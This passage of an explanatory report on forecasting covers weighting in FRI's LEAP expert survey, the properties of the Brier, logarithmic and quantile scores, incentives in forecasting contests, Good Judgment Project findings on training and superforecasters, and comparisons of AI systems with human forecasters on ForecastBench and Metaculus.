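People with ties to effective altruism were thus twice as common among respondents as on the lists, and lab staff were less than half as common. Raking left the headline results unchanged. When Murphy and colleagues compared the median forecasts with and without weights, the typical difference was zero and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations, which is modest given how widely the experts disagreed.

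This is reassuring about the traits FRI recorded, though two large corrections may have partly cancelled out. If effective altruists and lab staff both expect faster progress than other experts, giving less weight to effective altruists lowers the median and giving more weight to lab staff raises it. Publishing the results of each adjustment separately would show whether this happened.

#### Traits that nobody recorded

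Raking assumes that people who reply resemble people of the same recorded type who don't. Two economists of the same age, sex and experience can differ in how much they enjoy thinking about AI, and the one who enjoys it more is probably more likely to join a three-year panel on it. FRI has no measure of that enjoyment for the thousands who didn't join. If people who enjoy thinking about AI also tend to expect faster progress, LEAP's forecasts overstate how much progress experts as a whole expect, and giving more weight to the economists who did reply won't correct this. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they chose might not capture all the variation in opinion.

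The public sample has a similar problem. FRI can weight it to match the country by age, income and party, but most people in the sample had already taken part in forecasting projects lasting several weeks. Few Americans have done anything like that, and weighting can't add the views of people who would never sign up.

Short surveys of the people who refused to take part would help more than further weighting. If FRI paid 100 of them, chosen at random, a generous fee to answer two or three of the same questions, it could see whether their forecasts differed from the panel's.

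### Do the four groups disagree?

FRI compared all six pairs of its four expert groups on 68 forecasts for which it was clear which answers meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If the groups held identical views, there would be about 20 significant differences by chance. The comparisons overlap heavily, because each group appears in half of them and many of the forecasts cover the same question at different dates, so 32 is not clearly more than chance would produce.

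Murphy and colleagues conclude that experts' fields explain little of their disagreement, and they question the popular idea that economists doubt AI while company employees oversell it. The results count against a large gap between the groups but are much weaker evidence against a moderate one. For comparison, a randomly chosen expert expects more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. With 60 or 70 people in each group, a test like FRI's would miss a difference of that size more than half the time.

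The "industry" group was also broad. Only 20 of its 76 respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the group comparisons used unweighted answers. Even if staff at those companies were much more optimistic than economists, the comparison might not show it.

A later study makes the broad similarity more believable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected American economic growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. Several of the same researchers ran both studies, so the later one isn't a fully independent check. The groups did differ on policy, with experts strongly favouring targeted help such as retraining, while the public also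 supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The mix of respondents may therefore matter more in a survey about policy than in one about growth.

### Prominence or a record of accuracy

FRI chose LEAP's experts for their standing and did not require them to show forecasting skill. This suits a survey of what policymakers' likely advisers believe, and prominent people may also know things that a general forecaster can't look up. Several panel members skip certain questions because they have inside information. This is proper, but it means that some of the best-informed answers are missing.

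Experts' professional standing is a poor guide to how accurately they forecast. In Tetlock's early research, qualifications didn't separate the better forecasters from the worse ones, and citation counts measure contributions to research rather than forecasting skill.

Superforecasters' record of accuracy is mainly in world politics, and their skill may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Almost all the surprises in that period were cases of faster progress than forecast, so anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have scored well, even without much skill. Todd's results are a reason to doubt that a record in politics is enough, but they don't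 show that experts would also do better in a period when progress was slower than expected.

FRI used its public sample to test whether choosing people by past accuracy would change the forecasts. It had earlier scores for 832 members on 24 short-term questions, such as Meta's share price and the average American temperature in May. Murphy and colleagues split these people into a more accurate group and a less accurate group of equal size and compared their views on the 68 AI forecasts. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on half of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%, so inviting only them would not have consistently shifted the forecasts towards faster or slower progress.

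## Scoring probability forecasts

FRI needed a numerical score for comparing forecasts with outcomes so that it could split its public sample into more and less accurate halves. For yes-or-no questions, most tournaments use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A woman who gives a 70% chance that her brother will come to dinner scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if he comes and 0.49 if he doesn't. Her sister, who gives a 40% chance, scores 0.36 if he comes and 0.16 if he doesn't. Anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

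Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, the error on "no" is as large as the error on "yes", so the score doubles and runs from 0 to 2. The public site Good Judgment Open still uses this version. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18. Scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both used the same version. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

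### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose someone believes an event has probability p but reports q. She expects to score (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, which gives

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The p(1 − p) part of the forecaster's expected loss comes from her uncertainty about the event, and she can't change it by reporting a different probability. Reporting q when she believes p adds (q − p)², which is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 70% and says 90%, she expects to lose an extra 0.04.

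Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, rewards forecasters for exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected distance is p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so the best report is always 0% or 100% unless p is exactly one half. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus illustrates the problem with a die. If your score is the probability you gave to the correct answer, an honest forecast of 17% for rolling a six earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

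FRI runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems forecast, and in 2026 it began reporting results as a "Brier Index". Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the index as 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index must be proper because it rises whenever the Brier score falls, but they withdrew that claim in March 2026. On a single question, the square root undoes the squaring and leaves the distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. The index is fine for displaying a ranking, but it would be a bad basis for paying forecasters.

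### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An average Brier score doesn't show what a forecaster is doing well or badly. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. For example, a forecaster might make ten forecasts, five at 80% and five at 20%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened | Total of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
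| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.40 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.20 |

The average score is 0.22. Its three parts are:

- **Calibration error** is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share that happened, averaged over the forecasts. The gap is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second, so the average is (0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.02.
- **Discrimination** is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of 40%. Both gaps are 0.2, so the average is 0.04.
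- **Uncertainty** depends only on the overall share and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty, for example 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this formula starting from the same algebra as the proof that the score is proper, but with the share of events that happened in place of the forecaster's belief. Statisticians call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to the resolution of a forecasting question.

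Uncertainty is the score of someone who gives every event the overall frequency, here 40%. Such a person is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about which events will happen. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error. This forecaster meets this test because her score of 0.22 is lower than the uncertainty of 0.24. She would have scored 0.20 if she had said 60% each time she said 80%. To improve her discrimination, she would have needed to know more about the events. With only ten forecasts, though, her poor calibration at 80% could easily be bad luck.

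### The logarithmic score

Under the convention that lower is better, the logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The 70% forecast of the brother's visit scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if he comes and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if he doesn't.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can offset, whereas the worst possible Brier score on a question is 1. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by allowing only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

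The Brier and logarithmic scores can also rank people differently when a question has more than two outcomes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One person gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second has the better logarithmic score because she put more probability on what happened, but the first has the better Brier score because the rest of her probability was more evenly spread. MacKay finds this unfair. The issue doesn't arise on yes-or-no questions, where the probability of one answer determines the other.

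### The quantile score

LEAP scores quantile forecasts with the pinball loss, also called the S-score. For a 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.25 for each point the forecast is too low and 0.75 for each point it is too high. These penalties are reversed for a 75% quantile, and both are 0.5 for the median.

Suppose the forecaster who gave 40%, 55% and 70% as her quantiles for the best FrontierMath score sees a result of 60%. Her 25% quantile is 20 points below the result, which adds 20 × 0.25 = 5 to her penalty. Her median is 5 points below and adds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and her 75% quantile is 10 points above and adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The total is 10, or 3.3 per quantile.

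Because the penalties are unequal, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports her true quantiles. If she raises her 25% quantile by one point, her penalty rises by 0.75 when the outcome is below it and falls by 0.25 when the outcome is above it. These effects balance when the outcome is three times as likely to be above as below, which is what a 25% quantile means. LEAP scores single best guesses by squared error, so her best answer there is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

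Quantile forecasts may also make it easier to identify skilled forecasters. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people about quantities such as the exchange rate of the rouble. People gave either five quantiles or probabilities for five ranges of values. Individuals' accuracy scores in the first and last forecasting surveys correlated at 0.58 in the quantile format and 0.26 in the probability format. Tournament organizers could therefore use quantiles to find the best forecasters with fewer questions. But some people entered quantiles in descending order, or rising and then falling, probably because they misunderstood the task. Such mistakes could cancel some of the benefit in a survey of the public.

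### Forecasts that change every day

In most tournaments people can revise a forecast until the question closes. GJ Open carries each forecast forward until its author changes it, computes a Brier score for every day, and averages them. Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. Anna says 60% for five days and 90% for the next five, so her score is 0.085. Ben waits until the ninth day, when newspapers treat the outcome as settled, and says 95%. His score is 0.0025, which is better than Anna's, although her forecasts were probably more useful.

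Tournaments have tried several ways to remove Ben's advantage. GJ Open compares each person's score with the crowd's and multiplies the difference by the share of days the person had a forecast, so Ben would keep only a fifth of his lead. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which people worked with machine forecasts, gave latecomers the median forecaster's score for the days they missed, according to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024).

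Ben still scores well under that rule if the median forecaster does. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, therefore treat a missed day as a 50% forecast. They also give later days more weight, because forecasting usually gets easier over time and late mistakes are less excusable. To the objection that early warnings may be worth more, they reply that someone who was right early and wrong late was probably lucky. That is a fair argument when the aim is to find skilled people, but a government that had to act in the first week would care most about that week's forecasts.

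Questions that can end early can also reward forecasters for exaggerating the probability at the start. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can become Yes at any time but can become No only at the end. Imagine a similar question open for 100 days, and a forecaster who says 90% for ten days and 0% after that. If the event happens on day ten and the average stops there, his score is an excellent 0.01. If it never happens, his ten bad days make up only a tenth of the average, and he scores 0.081. Metaculus removes the incentive by averaging over the whole planned period and entering a neutral score for the days after an early ending.

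### Easy and hard questions

Someone who knows that a coin is fair can't expect a Brier score better than 0.25 on its next toss, but anyone can score nearly zero on whether the sun will rise. Forecasters who choose their own questions can therefore improve their average by choosing easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average is 0.09 should skip every question with a true chance between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even if she knows the chance exactly.

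The usual remedy is to compare people only with others who answered the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the question's average score from each person's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Suppose the average is 0.10 on an easy question and 0.40 on a hard one, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20. Someone who scores 0.05 on the first and 0.20 on the second is one standard deviation better than average on both and gets the same credit for each.

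Timing can matter here too, so *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 from other people, who would have had much the same news.

These methods can still be unfair if strong forecasters concentrate on certain questions, because performing at the average there takes more skill than it does elsewhere. *An IRT forecasting model* addresses this by estimating forecasters' skill and questions' difficulty together, a method from school testing, where pupils may take different tests.

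To compare people and AI systems that answered different questions, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds the average difficulty, as described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). A score of 0.20 on a question of difficulty 0.25 becomes 0.07 if the average difficulty is 0.12. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the difficulty estimate is the Brier score of the market price or crowd forecast.

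Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reports in *The Copier Line* that FRI tested this adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. This is a large improvement, but real forecasters may behave less regularly than simulated ones.

Dominus also found that a published index can fall without any change in the forecasts behind it. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. On the market questions that have since resolved, their average Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's. Yet their index on these questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because new questions had raised the average difficulty, which FRI adds back to everyone's score. Readers who compare index figures from different months could mistake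 this for a decline in skill.

The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market on hard questions, so a set with many of them makes a forecaster look better. The effect was negligible for the superforecasters' set. Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, objects more generally that comparing people and AI on different questions is extrapolation. The company sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. Giving people and AI the same questions at the same time would settle it.

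### Prizes for first place

A proper score encourages honesty when people's rewards rise in proportion to their scores. Most contests instead reward whoever scores best. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers $150 regardless of accuracy, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), and rewarded accuracy with places on a leaderboard and superforecaster status.

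*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example in which two people forecast one event. One believes the chance is 80% and the other 90%. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Because she cares about the prize, she has a reason to exaggerate even though it worsens her expected Brier score.

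Some contestants do choose their forecasts to improve their rank. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball explained that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Contestants in the lead are tempted to be more cautious instead. MacKay was ahead in his mathematics department's World Cup tournament with a few games to go, so he made his forecasts more cautious than his actual beliefs. He won by 0.002, but later calculated that he would have needed a margin of about 0.02 to rule out luck.

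Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They propose a lottery instead. Each of the n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser then adds 1/n times the difference between that person's score and the average score of the others, using 1 minus the Brier score so that higher is better. If the event in the example happens, the honest forecasts score 0.96 and 0.99, and the chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5%. If it doesn't happen, the chances are 58.5% and 41.5%. A forecaster's chance rises linearly with her own score, so her best strategy is to report what she believes. The logarithmic score won't work because its unlimited penalty could push someone's chance below zero.

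The lottery rewards honest forecasts but often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for contests with many unrelated questions. The organiser holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize.

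The number of questions may have to be very large. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, and one forecaster always says 50% while another always says 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.01 on average. If the prize goes to the better total score, the first forecaster has a 98% chance of winning it after about 400 questions. With a lottery on each question, she has only a 50.5% chance of winning each one, and she needs about 40,000 questions to have the same 98% chance of the prize. An organiser with a few hundred questions might reasonably use total scores and accept some exaggerated forecasts.

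Metaculus divides prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total score relative to other forecasters. Squaring gives the highest scorers a disproportionately large share, but there is no single prize to gamble on, and Metaculus considers the scheme close to proper when there are many independent questions.

Murphy and colleagues adjust the scores for LEAP's accuracy prizes to account for each question's difficulty. For questions about quantities, they also adjust for the units, since an error of 10 means something different in billions of dollars than in percentage points. People who join late can win prizes in proportion to the share of questions they answer, and answering a question never reduces anyone's chance of a prize. They acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could encourage extreme forecasts, but they left the exact formula for a later update, so it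 is hard to judge how strong that incentive is. Questions about 2040 need a different kind of reward because nobody can score them in time.

### Rare events

Even with honest forecasters and a proper score, finding out who is better at forecasting rare events can take a very long time. Suppose unrelated events each have a true chance of 3%. One forecaster says 3% every time and the other says 0.4%, which is too low by a factor of more than seven. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only (0.03 − 0.004)² ≈ 0.00068 per question on average.

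Luck easily hides a difference that small. The person who said 0.4% scores better by 0.0009 when an event doesn't happen and worse by 0.051 when it does. He scores better on 97 questions in 100, so over 20 questions there is a 54% chance that none of the events happens and he scores better on every one.

MacKay gives a formula for the standard deviation of the difference between two people's scores on one question. It is twice the gap between their forecasts times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true chance. Here that is 2 × 0.026 × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.0089, or 13 times the average difference. Over N questions, the standard error, which measures the typical effect of luck on the average, is 0.0089/√N. The average difference reaches two standard errors after about 690 questions. By then about 21 of the events will have happened, and the worse forecaster will still be ahead about 2% of the time.

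The logarithmic score seems well suited to this case because it heavily penalizes forecasters who give low probabilities to things that happen. The average difference between the two forecasters' scores rises about 50-fold to 0.035, but the standard deviation rises about 40-fold to 0.35, so the test still needs about 400 questions. MacKay also describes a score designed for earthquakes and other exceptional events, in which the forecaster loses a little for every warning and a great deal for an earthquake she thought very unlikely. It also needs about 400 questions to distinguish these two forecasters, because changing the formula can't make up for how rarely the events happen.

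These calculations assume that the events are unrelated. AI disasters probably would be related, because one unexpected advance could make many of them happen together. A tournament with 690 questions about such disasters could therefore provide much less evidence than one with 690 questions about unrelated events.

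## Who forecasts well and what improves accuracy

Distinguishing a good forecaster from a poor one takes hundreds of questions about rare events, but far fewer about events of middling likelihood. Most questions in the ACE tournament were of the second kind, so the Good Judgment Project could measure its volunteers' skill and test ways of improving it. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions, so those conditions probably caused any large difference in accuracy between the groups.

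### Training and teamwork

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments from the tournament's first two years. In the first year, about 1,600 people took one of two short courses or none. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Others traded in prediction markets, which the paper does not cover.

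Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training covered imagining more possible futures, laying them out in decision trees, and avoiding two common errors: predicting too much change, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training started with reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases that supply a base rate. It also covered extending existing trends, guarding against overconfidence, and averaging estimates from models, polls and expert panels.

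Probability training worked better than scenario training, which worked better than no training. In the second year, the project kept only probability training and compared it with no training. The table gives Brier scores for that year on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used the 0-to-2 scale, so these figures are half of theirs.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
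|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, people scored 8% better with training, 18% better in teams, and 28% better with both than untrained people working alone. But trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week and no better in the last. The comparison may understate the effect of training, because some of the "untrained" people had taken the scenario course a year earlier. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) reports that training, which took less than an hour, improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the tournament's four years.

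The team effect is larger, but teams also received extra lessons in explaining forecasts and criticising them constructively, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having teammates from that of the lessons. Seeing other people's forecasts seems to explain little of the effect. In the middle weeks of the first year, untrained people scored 0.200 alone, 0.195 when they could see the crowd's forecasts, and 0.165 in teams. Team members who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, though this may be because keen forecasters comment more.

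The effects of training and teamwork on accuracy remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of revisions. They made this adjustment because trained people and team members might have scored well just because they forecast later, when the news had made the answer clearer.

### Were the superforecasters lucky?

The project picked its first 60 superforecasters by taking the top five people from each of the twelve first-year conditions. In the second year, they beat every other group by a wide margin. Their score in the first week of a question, 0.125, was about as good as the score of trained people working alone in the question's last week. A later study by the same team, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could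 60 days ahead.

AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next. If luck had determined the first year's ranking, only about 2% would have done so. Some of those who lost the title had presumably been lucky in the first year.

Some of that consistency may have come from their teammates. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Superforecasters*, notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* attributes their success to ability, practised skill, motivation and stimulating company, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The project could have put a random half of its top performers back into ordinary teams to measure how much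 of their lead they kept without elite teammates.

### Traits and habits

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events. The more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. They also spent longer on their forecasts and revised them more often. These are correlations, so a person who starts revising forecasts every day will not necessarily improve. People who enjoy the work probably revise more, read more and think harder, and any of these habits could explain their accuracy.

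Tetlock and Gardner report that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicted who would become a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence did. They also found that fine distinctions between probabilities made superforecasters more accurate. When Mellers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5%, their accuracy fell, whereas ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even when she rounded theirs to the nearest 20%.

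Test scores are most useful for choosing forecasters with no track record. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) found that the traits these tests measure helped predict accuracy early in a tournament, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results came in.

#### One forecast, step by step

One of the project's first questions was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Suppose a forecaster with these habits starts on 1 September 2011, with four months to go.

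She begins with base rates. Italy had had about 60 governments in the 65 years since 1946, or one every 13 months. If a government were equally likely to fall at any moment, the chance of a fall within four months would be 1 − e^(−4/13), or 26%. Berlusconi himself had resigned or lost office three times in about nine years as prime minister, which gives 11% by the same formula. She doesn't know which reference class is better, so she averages the two estimates and gets 19%.

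She considers the news only after that. Italy's borrowing costs are rising and Berlusconi's majority is thin, so she moves to 27%. On 14 October he narrowly wins a confidence vote, and she drops to 20%, partly because less time is left. On 8 November he loses his majority in a budget vote and promises to resign once parliament has passed a set of reforms, so she jumps to 96%. He resigns on 12 November. Most of her revisions are small, but a large one is right when the news nearly settles the question.

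Her average daily Brier score is about 0.54, much worse than the 0.25 she would have received by saying 50% every day. This doesn't show that she reasoned badly. If events she gives a 27% chance happen 27% of the time, she will average about 0.20 on them, which is better than 0.25. Starting from base rates improves scores over many questions because most governments survive most four-month periods, but it leads to a bad score when a government falls.

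### Superforecasters against specialists

The project's experiments compared superforecasters with other volunteers, who needed a bachelor's degree but no expertise in the subject. The publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's book describes superforecasters as 60% more accurate than "regular forecasters". That is plausible if the comparison is with untrained people working alone, since the superforecasters' lead over them grew from 46% in the first week to 73% in the last. Their lead over trained teams was 32% in the middle weeks. None of these figures compares superforecasters with professional experts in the subjects being forecast.

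In the best-known comparison with professionals, the project beat intelligence analysts who could read classified data, a result that *Getting It Righter* repeats in The Penn Gazette. But the analysts traded in a prediction market, while the project combined its volunteers' forecasts with formulas tuned for accuracy. The project's lead could have come from better forecasters, a better way of combining forecasts, or more effort. Effort could differ because an analyst who trades between other duties has less reason to revise a forecast than a volunteer hoping for a place on the leaderboard.

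The project's results are a good argument for adopting its methods. An intelligence agency needs accurate probabilities and has little reason to care which part of the system produced them. The analysts also had secret information, which should have given them an advantage. But the results don't establish that a superforecaster would beat an analyst who had the same time, training and teammates.

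More direct comparisons have shown less of an advantage for superforecasters. In the XPT, they and the subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions because they earned their reputation on questions that closed within months, which is weaker evidence of how well they can forecast over decades.

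### ForecastBench

Developers now use superforecasters as the standard for testing AI systems. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct test. Earlier researchers often tested language models on questions whose answers were already known, hoping that the models hadn't seen the answers in training. FRI avoids this problem by asking only about future events.

Every two weeks, FRI releases a set of questions, originally 1,000, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI generates the rest from public data, using templates such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. In the original design, developers forecast each of these "dataset" questions for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. FRI provisionally scored forecasts on unresolved market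 questions against the previous day's crowd forecast.

In the first round, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The median superforecast was significantly more accurate than the best of 17 language models (p < 0.001). Leading models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median member of the public, even when the models had access to news.

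The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compares models with the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. One reader objected that comparing one model with a crowd was unfair. This objection applies less to the newest systems, which combine several models.

#### When people expected AI to win

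In LEAP's fifth survey, which FRI published on 23 February 2026, respondents forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In a blog post, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

Good Judgment disputed this summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. FRI wrote in its full report that many respondents thought the milestone would mean little, but the blog post omitted that passage. Some respondents pointed out that the questions favour AI because many concern weather, sport and financial data. Others noted that developers could enter new systems every two weeks until one scored well by chance.

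Good Judgment is right that these reasons matter, and anyone who read only the blog post would have missed them. But FRI did say in the post that people debated the achievement's significance, and "bullish" is a fair word for a group that gave the earliest date. A superforecaster can expect AI to win soon and also think that the contest is a poor test without contradicting themselves.

#### The July 2026 announcement

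Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced a statistical tie in a Substack post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The post responded to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which Scott Alexander had published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The leading system came from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts, then uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

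FRI tested whether each system's score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 41% of the time. The values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy at the usual 5% level, but a test with more questions might show that the systems, especially those from xAI and DeepMind, are slightly worse.

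Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. FRI considers this significant because these questions often concern one-off events, for which a model can't simply look up a data series. On a preliminary leaderboard for the dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although the project's own experiments had shown the value of teams. It also objects that some market questions were more like dataset questions. FRI's examples included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. FRI acknowledges that the statistical link from 2024 to the present grows less reliable with time, and it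 planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another objection is that the AI systems might be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 scored worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that repeats a good market price can score well without adding information, but it would be of little use on a question that has no market.

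Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. In September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the AI's forecast fluctuated below 90% before rising toward theirs. Rates were cut, but a handful of decisions is far too few to rank forecasters, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison.

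### Contests on Metaculus

Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season, which avoids comparing AI systems with an old human baseline. According to Metaculus (2026), its FutureEval programme has a leaderboard of standard models, tournaments for AI forecasting systems ("bots"), and comparisons with the Metaculus community and with paid professionals called Pro Forecasters.

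In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it chose by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions.

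For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the Pros significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
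| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the Pros did. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for that difference, so the season provides almost no evidence that the Pros were better. The spring result had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a small lead for either side but not with a gap close to the one in 2025.

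Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. In spring, the Pros' combined forecast beat the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won.

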